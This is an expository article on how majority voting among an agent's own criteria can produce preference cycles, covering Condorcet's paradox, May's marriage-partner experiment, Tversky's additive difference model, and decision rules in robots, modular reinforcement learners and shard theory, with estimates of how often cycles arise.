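# Majority voting among an agent's own criteria: preference cycles and Arrow's theorem

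## Majority voting among one agent's criteria

Majority voting among criteria is a rule for choosing between options that differ in several respects. The agent compares the options two at a time and prefers the one that is better in more respects. The agent may be a person comparing flats, a company comparing suppliers, or a program that rates possible actions for speed, cost and safety. The rule causes no trouble with two options. With three or more, the agent can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option it picks, it prefers another. Students of elections have known since the eighteenth century that majority voting can produce the same cycle among candidates. The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in individuals' choices in the early 1950s, shortly after the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that other ways of combining rankings also have faults.

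### Three philosophers and three criteria

A criterion is one respect in which an agent ranks options, such as price or safety. Each criterion corresponds to a voter in an election. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) gives the example of somebody who judges the work of three philosophers, Dina, Ellie and Fumi, by its depth, elegance and funniness.

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Sum |
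|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One way to reach a verdict is to add up the scores. Dina then comes first with 11 points, Ellie second with 7 and Fumi last with 3. Another way is pairwise majority, under which the judge prefers A to B when more criteria favour A than favour B. This takes three comparisons:

- Dina against Ellie: Dina is deeper (10 to 5) and funnier (1 to 0), while Ellie is more elegant (2 to 0). Dina wins by two criteria to one.
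- Ellie against Fumi: Ellie is deeper (5 to 0) and more elegant (2 to 1), while Fumi is funnier (2 to 0). Ellie wins by two to one.
- Fumi against Dina: Fumi is more elegant (1 to 0) and funnier (2 to 1), while Dina is deeper (10 to 0). Fumi wins by two to one.

So the judge prefers Dina to Ellie, Ellie to Fumi, and Fumi to Dina. This is a cycle, a sequence of strict preferences that ends where it began.

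A profile is the full list of how each criterion ranks the options. In this profile, depth gives the order Dina, Ellie, Fumi; elegance gives Ellie, Fumi, Dina; and funniness gives Fumi, Dina, Ellie. Each ranking is transitive, meaning that if it puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C, so no single criterion is at fault. The majority preference is not transitive, because a different pair of criteria makes up the majority in each comparison. Depth and funniness put Dina over Ellie, depth and elegance put Ellie over Fumi, and elegance and funniness put Fumi over Dina. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle, if A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. With three criteria and no ties within any of them, two options cannot tie in a majority vote, so every failure of transitivity among three options is a cycle.

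Adding scores can never produce a cycle, because it gives each option a single total. If the totals are 11, 7 and 3, the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first also beats the third. The same holds for any rule that gives each option one fixed number and prefers the higher number. Pairwise majority voting instead compares options two at a time, so it can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

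The two rules also use different information. Pairwise majority needs only the order of the options on each criterion (ordinal information), while addition also needs how much the options differ (cardinal information). The difference matters most in the comparison of Fumi with Dina. Dina loses under majority voting, although she is ahead by ten points on depth and behind by only one point on each of the other two criteria. Muñoz considers this insensitivity to the size of differences the real problem with majority voting as a moral principle. In a parallel case, where three people choose a snack, he notes that multiplying the strongest person's desires by a million would not change the vote.

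However, adding cardinal scores requires the judge to decide first how much depth is worth a given amount of elegance, and to be ready to defend that exchange rate. Suppose the judge marks depth on a narrower scale, giving 0.2, 0.1 and 0 where the table has 10, 5 and 0. The sums become 1.2 for Dina, 2.1 for Ellie and 3 for Fumi, which reverses the ranking. The order on every criterion is the same as before. Counting criteria uses only those orders, so it needs no exchange rate and still produces the same cycle.

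### Why an agent would count criteria

Much of the rule's appeal is that it needs no exchange rates between criteria. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit say the rule is most tempting when the agent thinks the criteria equally important, finds it hard to trade one off against another, and knows only how the options rank on each. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi gives the everyday example of somebody who compares three universities on research, teaching and external impact, and regards these criteria as roughly equal in importance. The rankings have the same form as those of the three philosophers and lead to the same cycle.

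There is also a formal argument for the rule. May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out for voters. In terms of criteria they come to this:

1. The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
2. It treats all criteria alike.
3. It treats both options alike.
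4. It responds to changes in the right direction: if the count is level and one criterion switches to A, then A wins, and a switch to A never costs A its lead.

An agent that accepts all four conditions must choose between two options by majority vote among its criteria. The second condition is the easiest to doubt, since few car buyers would give colour the same weight as brakes. Even where that condition is reasonable, the theorem covers only one pair of options at a time, so it does not rule out cycles, which involve the agent's preferences over several pairs.

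Requiring a larger majority makes cycles harder to produce but does not rule them out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine an agent that compares two options on twelve criteria and finds one of them better on eleven. A rule of preferring whichever option wins on at least eleven of the twelve criteria can cycle as soon as there are twelve options, even though it would be very natural to call the winning option better. In one such cycle, the first criterion ranks the options in order from 1 to 12. The second starts at option 2 and puts option 1 last, the third starts at option 3 and puts options 1 and 2 last, and so on. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every criterion except the second, option 2 beats option 3 on every criterion except the third, and so on, until option 12 beats option 1 on every criterion except the first.

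A cycle under this rule needs at least twelve options. Each of the twelve criteria is consistent, so it must disagree with at least one link of any cycle. That makes at least twelve disagreements, and the rule allows only one per link. The example of the three philosophers uses the same construction with three options and three criteria.

### Condorcet's sixty voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the original version of the problem in 1785. He wanted elections to rest on head-to-head comparisons between candidates, and he saw that the results can contradict one another even when every voter has a consistent ranking. This is now called Condorcet's paradox. Barnett's *The French Connection* gives Condorcet's own example in English. Among 60 voters, B beats C by 42 votes to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27. Condorcet also counted the eight possible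 combinations of results for three candidates. Six produce a ranking and two produce cycles, one in each direction.

Condorcet thought his method could still be used despite the paradox. He proposed accepting the results in order of the size of their majorities and disregarding the weakest where it conflicts with the others. In his example, the majority of 33 votes for A over B is the weakest, so it is dropped and B wins. This remedy does not help the judge of the three philosophers, because all three majorities there are equal, at two to one. Equal majorities arise easily when there are few criteria.

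The paradox seems to be rare in real electorates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined survey data on 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust case. They suggest that one or a few lines of political conflict shape most voters' opinions of parties and candidates, which limits how much their rankings vary. The result is not good evidence about criteria such as price and quality, which often rank options in opposite orders.

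### May's marriage partners

May, a mathematician at Carleton College in Minnesota, questioned the economists' notion of utility. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Somebody who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no such function, because the number for x would have to be greater than itself. May saw that the theory could therefore be tested by looking for such cycles in people's preferences. Where they occur, economists should not describe those preferences with a utility function. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, counts May's study among the first two experiments on transitivity. May presented it to the Econometric Society in Chicago at the end of December 1952 and published it in January 1954.

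The subjects were 62 college students. May asked them to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, whom he described by intelligence, looks and wealth.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The students saw the candidates in pairs, at different times. They had to choose one candidate from each pair and could not answer "indifferent". The profile is the same as that of the three philosophers. A is ahead of B in intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of C in intelligence and looks, and C is ahead of A in looks and wealth. A student who goes by the majority of the criteria will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

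Seventeen students made choices that formed this cycle, and none produced the opposite one. The other 45 gave consistent answers, with 21 ranking the candidates from most to least intelligent and 24 ranking them in some other order. May explained the 17 cycles by saying that these students chose whichever candidate was superior on two of the three criteria.

May (1954) concluded in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory, whether ordinal or cardinal, does not even approximately reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations. He argued that utility requires transitivity, that cycles appear in experiments, and that theory predicts cycles when people judge by numerous criteria. He thought this also applied to ordinary consumption, since the bundles of goods in economic theory have many components and a buyer may rank the bundles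 by conflicting criteria. He wrote that economists should stop asking whether preferences are transitive and instead ask, "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?"

### How much the 17 cycles prove

The fact that 17 of the 62 students had cyclic preferences is weak evidence by itself. If each student had tossed a coin to choose between each pair, Condorcet's eight combinations would have been equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so on average a quarter of the students, or 15 to 16, would have had cyclic preferences by chance.

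The direction of the cycles is much stronger evidence. Students who chose by tossing a coin would cycle equally often in both directions, and the chance that all 17 cycles would go the way majority voting predicts is about 1 in 131,000. Moscati found that some later authors attributed the cycles to the lack of an "indifferent" answer. The direction weakens this objection too, because students who had no preference and picked at random should have produced cycles in both directions.

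Another kind of random choice fits May's numbers rather well. If a student judges each pair by whichever single criterion comes to mind, and all three are equally likely to come to mind each time, the student picks the candidate favored by most criteria two times out of three. The chance of the predicted cycle is then 8/27, or about 30 percent, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 1/27, or about 4 percent. Sixty-two such students would produce about 18 predicted cycles and 2 opposite ones, where May found 17 and none. They would also produce about 9 rankings by intelligence, but May found 21, so at least some of his students probably did use intelligence throughout. For the 17 students with cycles, three answers each are too few to show whether they counted criteria or switched between them. Repeating the questions would help, since a student who counts criteria should produce the same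 cycle again, while a student who switches would do so less than a third of the time.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that May ran the study rather informally and that the choices between marriage partners were hypothetical. A student who noticed a contradiction in an earlier answer would have lost nothing by letting it stand. May also wrote the descriptions so that the criteria would conflict as much as possible. The share of students who cycled, 27 percent, is therefore not an estimate of how often people cycle in choices that weren't designed to make their criteria conflict.

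May's result does limit how common majority voting could have been in this group. Everyone who applies the rule to May's profile without error must cycle, so the 45 consistent students were doing something else. Bar-Hillel and Margalit infer that the rule did not appeal overwhelmingly to the students, and the economist Hendrik Houthakker, in a 1961 survey, called May's results encouraging for transitivity. More recently, Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners and rarely found cycles. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) argues more broadly that clear evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences is still missing.

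May's claim that utility theory fails even approximately goes further than his data. A separate utility function for each student can reproduce all three answers of the 45 consistent students and two of the three answers of each student who cycled, or 169 of the 186 answers (91 percent). That is a fair approximation by most standards. His claim therefore has to rest on the third, theoretical part of his argument, which depends on how many people choose by counting criteria and how often their criteria conflict. The experiment does provide a real example of the predicted pattern, from people who faced a simple choice and had no reason to be confused by it.

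### The questions to ask about a particular agent

May asked under what conditions transitivity fails. For someone judging a single agent, human or artificial, this becomes several questions, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Can the agent's decision rule cycle at all? A rule that gives each option one fixed number cannot, and a rule that counts criteria can.
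2. If it can, how often will it? This depends on the number of criteria and options, and on how far the criteria agree.
3. What would it cost to use another rule? Arrow's theorem restricts the choice among rules that work from rankings alone.
4. Do the conditions of that theorem hold inside a single agent? Two voters may have no common scale for their wishes, but two criteria of one agent perhaps do.
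5. Does the agent in fact cycle when somebody tests it, and can the test tell a settled cycle from inconsistent answers?
6. Can an outsider profit from the cycle? The usual worry is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money.
7. If the agent learns, will training remove the cycle?

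## Finding out whether an agent's internal decision rule can cycle

An agent can make a hundred consistent choices and still have a cycle among options that it has not yet compared. Where somebody can find out what its decision rule is, the rule is therefore better evidence than the record. The thing to examine is the agent's internal arbitration, meaning whatever process turns the rankings or bids of its criteria into one choice. Four questions sort out most cases:

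1. Does each option get one score, which stays the same whatever else is on the menu (the set of options on offer in one choice)? If it does, and the agent takes the highest score, the agent cannot cycle.
2. Does the agent compare options criterion by criterion and then combine the comparisons? With three or more criteria, such a rule can cycle unless every difference counts in proportion to its size.
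3. Does the agent change course only when all its parts agree? This leaves gaps in its preferences but makes no cycle. Whatever fills the gaps needs a check of its own.
4. Does the agent draw one criterion at random for each choice and follow it? Every decision then fits a consistent ranking, but the totals over many decisions can cycle.

The three philosophers, with their original scores, make a convenient test case. Different rules give the following results:

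| Rule | Dina or Ellie | Ellie or Fumi | Fumi or Dina | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | Dina | Ellie | Dina | ranking |
| Pairwise majority | Dina | Ellie | Fumi | cycle |
| Unanimity | no preference | no preference | no preference | gaps |
| One criterion at random | Dina, 2 times in 3 | Ellie, 2 times in 3 | Fumi, 2 times in 3 | totals cycle |
| Rescale the scores to each menu, then add | Dina | Ellie | Fumi | cycle |

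### Scoring each option separately

Instead of adding, the judge could use each philosopher's score on their best criterion as a fixed score, which gives Dina 10, Ellie 5 and Fumi 2. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that such scores rule out cycles just as sums do.

Checking whether a computer program gives each option a fixed score is often easy. If the program reads one option at a time, outputs a number and keeps no memory of earlier options, the number cannot depend on the other options. This holds even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands.

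### Giving every subagent a veto

A subagent is a part of an agent modelled as having preferences of its own. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a model in which an agent consists of several subagents and makes a change only if none of them objects. In his example, one subagent wants pepperoni on a pizza whether or not it has mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not it has pepperoni. The agent won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free.

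Such an agent cannot cycle, because every swap it accepts makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. If a series of swaps returned to its start, some subagent would have to be better off with the same pizza, which is impossible. Wentworth also argues the converse, that if preferences among a finite number of options contain no cycle, some committee with vetoes reproduces them.

The veto prevents cycles, and the use of subagents has little to do with it. If depth, elegance and funniness are subagents with vetoes, the judge never swaps one philosopher for another, because at least one subagent objects to each swap. The judge does cycle when the same subagents decide by majority vote.

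A veto rule also does not determine which of two unranked options the agent picks when it has nothing yet. The rule that settles this choice can create a cycle even if it looks harmless. Suppose the agent goes by alphabetical order whenever its subagents disagree. They all prefer Z to A, but they disagree about M and A and about M and Z. The agent then prefers A to M and M to Z because of alphabetical order, and Z to A because its subagents agree.

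Wentworth has since changed his mind about how widely this model applies. If subagents can make binding commitments, they should be able to agree on swaps that benefit each of them in the long run, even if one loses from a particular swap. Such agreements would fill many of the gaps in the agent's preferences.

His model also gives a reason to describe the options carefully. An agent may prefer New York to Boston when it arrives from Washington, and Boston to New York when it arrives from Philadelphia. Someone who records only the cities will see a contradiction, but it disappears if they also record the route.

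### Drawing a criterion at random

Suppose the judge is a mixture of orderings, meaning that it randomly picks one of the three criteria for each comparison and follows that criterion's ranking. The option that most criteria favour then wins about two comparisons in three. Over many comparisons, Dina usually beats Ellie, Ellie usually beats Fumi and Fumi usually beats Dina. The totals form a cycle, although the judge followed a consistent ranking every time.

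Tversky defines an agent as preferring x to y if it chooses x more than half the time, and by that definition this judge does have cyclic preferences. The definition is suitable for predicting a long run of decisions. It is less suitable for finding out how the agent decides, because a judge who counts criteria and makes a mistake in every third comparison would produce the same totals.

Random errors in a fixed score do not have this effect. If the chance of choosing x over y depends only on the gap between their scores, the option with the higher score wins more than half the time, so the totals follow the order of the scores. This covers softmax, a common formula for turning scores into probabilities, as long as the scores do not depend on the menu. Such an agent also meets a stricter condition. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y,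 and at least as often as y beats z.

### Adding up differences

Many rules compare options criterion by criterion, and Tversky's additive difference model covers a large family of them. To compare x with y, the agent works out how far x is ahead on each criterion, with a negative number where x is behind. It then applies a function that determines how much a lead of that size counts, and adds up the results. It prefers x if the total is positive:

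φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0

Here δ₁ is x's lead on the first criterion, φ₁ is the function for that criterion, and n is the number of criteria. Tversky requires the functions to be continuous and increasing. A deficit must also count against x as much as an equal lead counts for it, so φ(−δ) = −φ(δ).

If every function is linear, so that a lead counts in strict proportion to its size, the model amounts to adding up weighted scores for each option and comparing the totals. Tversky proved how far the functions can depart from this without making the preferences intransitive:

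- With one criterion, preferences are always transitive.
- With two criteria, they are transitive if and only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit.
- With three or more criteria, they are transitive if and only if all the functions are linear.

An evenly spaced version of the philosophers' scores shows why three criteria are so restrictive.

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
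|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellie | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each philosopher has 3 points in total. Dina is one point ahead of Ellie on two criteria and two points behind on the other, and the same is true of Ellie against Fumi and of Fumi against Dina. If the judge uses the same function φ for all three criteria, each comparison comes to 2φ(1) − φ(2). This is zero only if a two-point lead counts exactly twice as much as a one-point lead. If it counts for less, Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi and Fumi beats Dina. If it counts for more, the cycle is reversed.

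Tversky's proof covers differences of every size and allows a different function for each criterion. He first applies the result for two criteria to each pair of criteria, which shows that all the functions must be the same apart from their units. He then shows that leads of a and b on two criteria must together count for as much as a single lead of a + b. The only continuous, increasing functions with this property are linear. The proof concerns cases where x ties with y and y ties with z, but x does not tie with z. If scores can vary continuously, small improvements to two of the options turn such a case into a full cycle.

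Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a gambler whose choices follow the same arithmetic. Three bets each pay $100, $200 or $300, depending on which of three equally likely events occurs, but each bet assigns the prizes to the events in a different order. The gambler compares each prize with what the rejected bet would have paid, and gives more weight to two chances of being $100 ahead than to one chance of being $200 behind. He therefore prefers the first bet to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, although each bet gives him a one-in-three chance of each prize.

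Pairwise majority is the case in which only the sign of each difference counts, with 1 for a lead, −1 for a deficit and 0 for a tie. The sum is then positive when more criteria favour x than y. The sign function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so it does not meet Tversky's requirements, but functions that do can come arbitrarily close to it. For example, suppose the judge raises the size of each difference to some power and keeps its sign. A power of 1 gives ordinary addition, and as the power approaches zero, the rule approaches pairwise majority.

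With the original scores, Fumi is one point ahead of Dina on two criteria and ten points behind on depth. Fumi therefore beats Dina if 10 raised to the chosen power is less than 2, which means a power below about 0.30. The other two comparisons come out the same way at every power between 0 and 1, so the judge's preferences form a cycle when the power is below about 0.30 and a ranking when it is above. With a power of 0.5, the judge ranks these philosophers consistently but has a cycle among the evenly spaced ones. The theorem guarantees a cycle somewhere among the possible options, but the agent may never meet the options in that cycle.

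A threshold can produce a cycle with only two criteria. Tversky describes an employer who prefers the more intelligent of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise prefers the more experienced one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give three applicants who form a cycle under this rule: one with an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, one with 117 and three years, and one with 120 and none. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on intelligence. The employer ignores small differences in intelligence but not in experience, so the two functions differ by more than their units.

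Bar-Hillel and Margalit write that a non-linear additive difference model guarantees intransitivity. Under Tversky's conditions, this is true for three or more criteria, but not always for two. If an agent applies the same curve to both criteria, the curve doesn't affect which option wins, so it cannot create a cycle. Counting the criteria that favor each option cannot produce a cycle with two criteria either, because one option beats another only if it is better on one criterion and no worse on the other.

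Comparing options criterion by criterion has practical advantages. Tversky notes that it is easier to compare two candidates' intelligence than to work out the combined value of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. An agent can also cancel out differences that are roughly equal. He also expects that voters are more likely to form a separate opinion of each political candidate if the candidates present their whole programmes in turn, and more likely to compare them on each issue if the campaign goes through the issues one by one.

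These advantages come with a risk, because people's sense of a difference is rarely proportional to its size. Tversky gives the example of a car buyer who starts with the simplest model at $2,089. Power steering, a radio, power brakes and other accessories each seem worth their small extra cost, and the price climbs to $2,593. The buyer may then decide that the accessories together are not worth $504 and prefer the simplest model again.

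A rule can also cycle without adding values. Pirlot and Bouyssou analyse a wider class of models that still compare options on each criterion but replace subtraction and addition with more general ways of combining values. This class allows intransitive preferences, and they note that it includes many known rules for combining criteria.

### Votes in robots and learning agents

Some AI systems contain parts that vote, but "voting" can refer to rules with very different properties. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a control system for mobile robots in which separate modules, called behaviours, vote on each possible action. An arbiter then selects the action that best satisfies the system's prioritised goals. It does not average the modules' commands, because the average of a command to pass a tree on the left and a command to pass it on the right would steer the robot into the tree.

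Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* describes two versions of this system. In one, the behaviours express preferences among possible actions, and the arbiter adds up the votes and takes the action with the highest sum. In the other, the behaviours rate possible states of the world, and the arbiter uses a map of these ratings to evaluate actions. Both versions give each action a total value. If that value doesn't depend on which other actions are available, neither version can cycle, even though the first involves voting.

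Unlike votes in a majority count, these votes can be large or small. If depth, elegance and funniness were three behaviours that voted with the original scores, Dina would get 11 votes and Fumi 3. If each behaviour instead had a single vote for the best option on the menu, Fumi would beat Dina two votes to one, and the cycle would return. To classify a voting system, we therefore need to know whether a vote measures how good an option is or shows only that it is better than the others on offer.

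Reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards, often use summed votes as well. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit on a grid of 25 squares, with one module that learns to find food and another that learns to avoid a wolf. In the usual design, each module estimates the long-run reward of every action, and the rabbit takes the action with the highest total. Preferences based on these totals cannot cycle if the estimates stay fixed, but the modules' estimates must share a common scale. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit's performance settled at a lower level.

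Their alternative, Arbi-Q, trains a further learner, the arbitrator, to pick which module decides in each situation, for example the wolf module when the wolf is close, instead of adding the modules' estimates. The arbitrator has its own reward. Rescaling the wolf module's rewards did not harm this version. It can still cycle in principle, because different modules may decide between different options. Suppose the depth module decides between Dina and Ellie and between Ellie and Fumi, while the elegance module decides between Fumi and Dina. The agent then has the same cycle as under majority voting, although a single module made each decision. Whether a trained arbitrator would divide the decisions this way depends on its reward.

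### Scores that change with the menu

A designer whose modules use different scales may want to rescale their scores before adding them. This can turn a safe rule into a majority vote. Suppose the judge rescales each criterion so that the best philosopher on the menu gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With only two philosophers on the menu, the better one on each criterion gets 1 and the other gets 0, whether they differed by ten points or one. Each philosopher's total is then the number of criteria on which they win, so comparing totals produces the cycle.

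*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) develops variance voting, a rule with a similar property for agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. The agent gives each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and rates the possible actions under each theory. It subtracts the average rating under a theory from each rating under that theory and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. It multiplies these scores by the theory's credence to get votes, then adds up each action's votes across theories and takes the action with the highest total.

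In a single decision between two actions, each theory's rescaled ratings are always 1 and −1. Its vote for one action and against the other therefore equals its credence, however strong its preference. If three equally credible theories ranked the options as the philosophers' criteria do, the resulting choices would cycle over three separate two-option decisions.

Ecoffet and Lehman's own agents average the variance over all the situations they encounter. This preserves some information about how much is at stake in each decision. Once the averages are fixed, the rule is a weighted sum, which cannot cycle as long as the theories' ratings do not depend on which actions are available. A change in the range of available actions can still alter the weights.

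In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the agent can let a runaway trolley hit several people or divert it towards one person. Under utilitarianism, all harms count equally, so diverting the trolley is better if it reduces the number of people harmed. Under the rival theory, a form of deontology, only harm that the agent causes counts, so doing nothing is better. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that harms a very large number of people. Neither theory ever favours this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The extra action increases the spread of the utilitarian ratings more than that of the deontological ones, so rescaling the ratings shrinks the utilitarian vote on whether to divert the trolley.

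The effect can be large. If we apply the formula only to a single decision with ten people on the main track, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Making the doomsday action available raises that threshold to 77 percent.

Their other rule, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes. In a single choice between two actions, a theory's best strategy is to cast all its votes for the action it prefers, however slight the preference. Ecoffet and Lehman found that, with two theories, the one with the higher credence always won, regardless of the stakes. With three equally credible theories, any two that agreed would outvote the third, so the rule would reduce to pairwise majority voting. The stakes had some influence when the theories had to save some votes for a second decision.

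The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting. An agent can therefore pass a test that adds an unattractive option and still have a rule that cycles when it compares options in pairs.

People's weights can change with the menu too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment in which people gave more weight to a criterion if they had scores on it for both options. In their illustration, the first student has an A in English and a B in mathematics, the second has a B in English and an A in history, and the third has an A in mathematics and a B in history. Each pair of students shares one subject. Someone who gives extra weight to the shared subject will prefer the first student to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

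### What shard theory implies

Shard theory is a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how reinforcement learning shapes an agent's values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. For example, a baby that has enjoyed juice may develop a shard that makes it reach for juice when some is nearby.

Shard theory describes shards as bidding for plans, which does not imply pairwise majority voting. A shard influences planning in ways that have worked before. For example, if remembering the taste of juice has often led to plans for getting juice, the juice shard comes to trigger that memory at suitable moments. As of late 2022, the theory did not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action, so it left open whether an agent made of shards can cycle.

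If the agent chooses the plan with the highest total bid or the strongest single bid, each plan has one score, and there is no cycle as long as the bids do not depend on the menu. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) suggests that shards are circuits in a neural network that compete through a normalising step such as softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the actions' final scores, so applying it to them cannot create a cycle. But if the network applies softmax to the circuits' influence, the weight of each circuit can change from one menu to another, and this can create a cycle.

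The same essay leaves open how shards could form coalitions, but suggests that circuits might activate one another. This would only change how strongly each circuit affects the scores, so it would not be majority voting either.

The more likely source of cycles is the dependence on context that defines a shard, because the options on offer are part of the context. Imagine an agent that chooses between cake, soup and salad. A taste shard always bids 2 for cake, 1 for soup and 0 for salad. A health shard becomes active only when there is cake on the menu, and then bids 3 for salad and nothing for the other two. The agent adds up the bids each time:

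- Cake against soup: cake wins by 2 to 1.
- Soup against salad: there is no cake, so the health shard is inactive, and soup wins by 1 to 0.
- Salad against cake: the health shard is active, and salad wins by 3 to 2.

The agent prefers cake to soup, soup to salad and salad to cake. The cycle arises because salad has a score of 0 next to soup and 3 next to cake. No part of the agent counts criteria or compares options in pairs.

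The same can happen in any network that receives several options in one input, such as a language model with two options in its prompt. Each influence on an action may depend on the whole input, so the network's choices can cycle even though it adds these influences up. If the scores are accessible, one can present the same option alongside different competitors and check whether its score changes. A change that affects all the options on a menu equally cannot cause a cycle, because it leaves their order the same. If some options gain or lose relative to others, a cycle is possible, though not certain.

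*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* proposes predicting an agent's behaviour from a function that gives each shard's bid in each context. In one example, one shard is for moving towards cheese and another is for moving to the upper right corner, with the distance from the cheese as a possible context. The proposal would fail if no consistent function predicted what the agent does, or if the function merely listed the agent's move in every situation. The second failure matters especially for cycles, because a list with a separate entry for every menu can reproduce any cycle and so gives no grounds for predicting what the agent will choose from a new menu.

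## Estimating how often a majority of criteria will cycle

Whether an agent that counts criteria will cycle depends on its profile. Someone who knows the profile can check for cycles directly, without estimating, by working out the majority preference for each pair of options and then looking at every set of three. If there are no ties, sets of three are enough, because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

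If the profile is unknown, estimating how often a majority will cycle requires an assumption about which profiles are likely. The usual assumption, which election theorists call impartial culture, is that each criterion is equally likely to rank the options in any order, regardless of how the other criteria rank them.

### Three criteria and three options

There are six ways to rank three options, so three criteria have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, counted how many of them cycle. If at least two criteria have the same ranking, that ranking is the majority preference and there is no cycle. So a cycle needs three different rankings, and each option must come first in one of them, second in another and last in the third. Only two sets of rankings qualify. ABC, BCA and CAB give one cycle, and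 ACB, CBA and BAC give the opposite one. There are six ways to distribute each set among three criteria, so 12 of the 216 profiles cycle, or 5.6 percent.

The risk rises slowly with the number of criteria. Guilbaud gives 7.0 percent for five, 7.8 percent for nine and 8.4 percent for 25. For a very large number, it approaches

1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3) ≈ 0.0877, or about 8.8 percent.

This is far below the 25 percent that would result from tossing a coin for each pair, because each criterion is consistent. If a criterion ranks A above B, the chance that it also ranks A above C is two in three, so an option that wins one comparison tends to win others.

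### More options

The risk grows much faster with the number of options. The table uses figures that Harrison-Trainor (2020) collected or computed in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*. An overall winner is an option that beats every other option.

| Options | No overall winner, 3 criteria | No overall winner, very many criteria | A cycle somewhere, very many criteria |
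|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% | 47% |

The last two columns differ because a cycle may involve only the lower-ranked options. An agent with such a cycle can still choose the overall winner, and then it has no reason to switch. With eight options, the chance of having no overall winner is 27 percent for three criteria and 42 percent for very many.

An agent that compares hundreds of products on a few criteria is less likely to find an overall winner. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) studies this kind of case, with few voters and many options. For any fixed number of criteria above one, the chance of an overall winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. With three criteria and m options, the chance is approximately 2.78/√m when m is large, or about one in four for 100 options and 9 percent for 1,000.

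### Any pattern is possible

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, even though each criterion is consistent. His method uses two criteria for each pair of options. If A should beat B, one criterion ranks A first, B second and the other options after them in some order. The second criterion ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both criteria rank A above B, but they rank every other pair in opposite orders, so they affect only this one comparison. Repeating this for each pair gives the whole pattern.

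For ten options, this method takes 90 criteria, but *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) cites a later construction that needs at most two more criteria than there are options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) report in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that three criteria can produce every pattern among up to seven options, and five criteria every pattern among up to twelve. Five criteria cannot produce every pattern among 22 options. An observer who knows only an agent's strict preferences among seven options therefore cannot rule out that the agent is choosing by majority vote among three criteria.

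However, Harrison-Trainor found that more cyclic patterns tend to be rarer under impartial culture. With five options and very many criteria, a given ranking is about 76 times as likely as a given version of the most cyclic pattern, in which each option beats exactly two others.

### Options that vary continuously

Many agents choose amounts, such as how much time or money to spend on each of several tasks. McKelvey (1979) showed in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that majority voting over options with several continuous dimensions generally produces cycles that cover almost all the options, so a series of majority decisions can lead from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem assumes that each voter's preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

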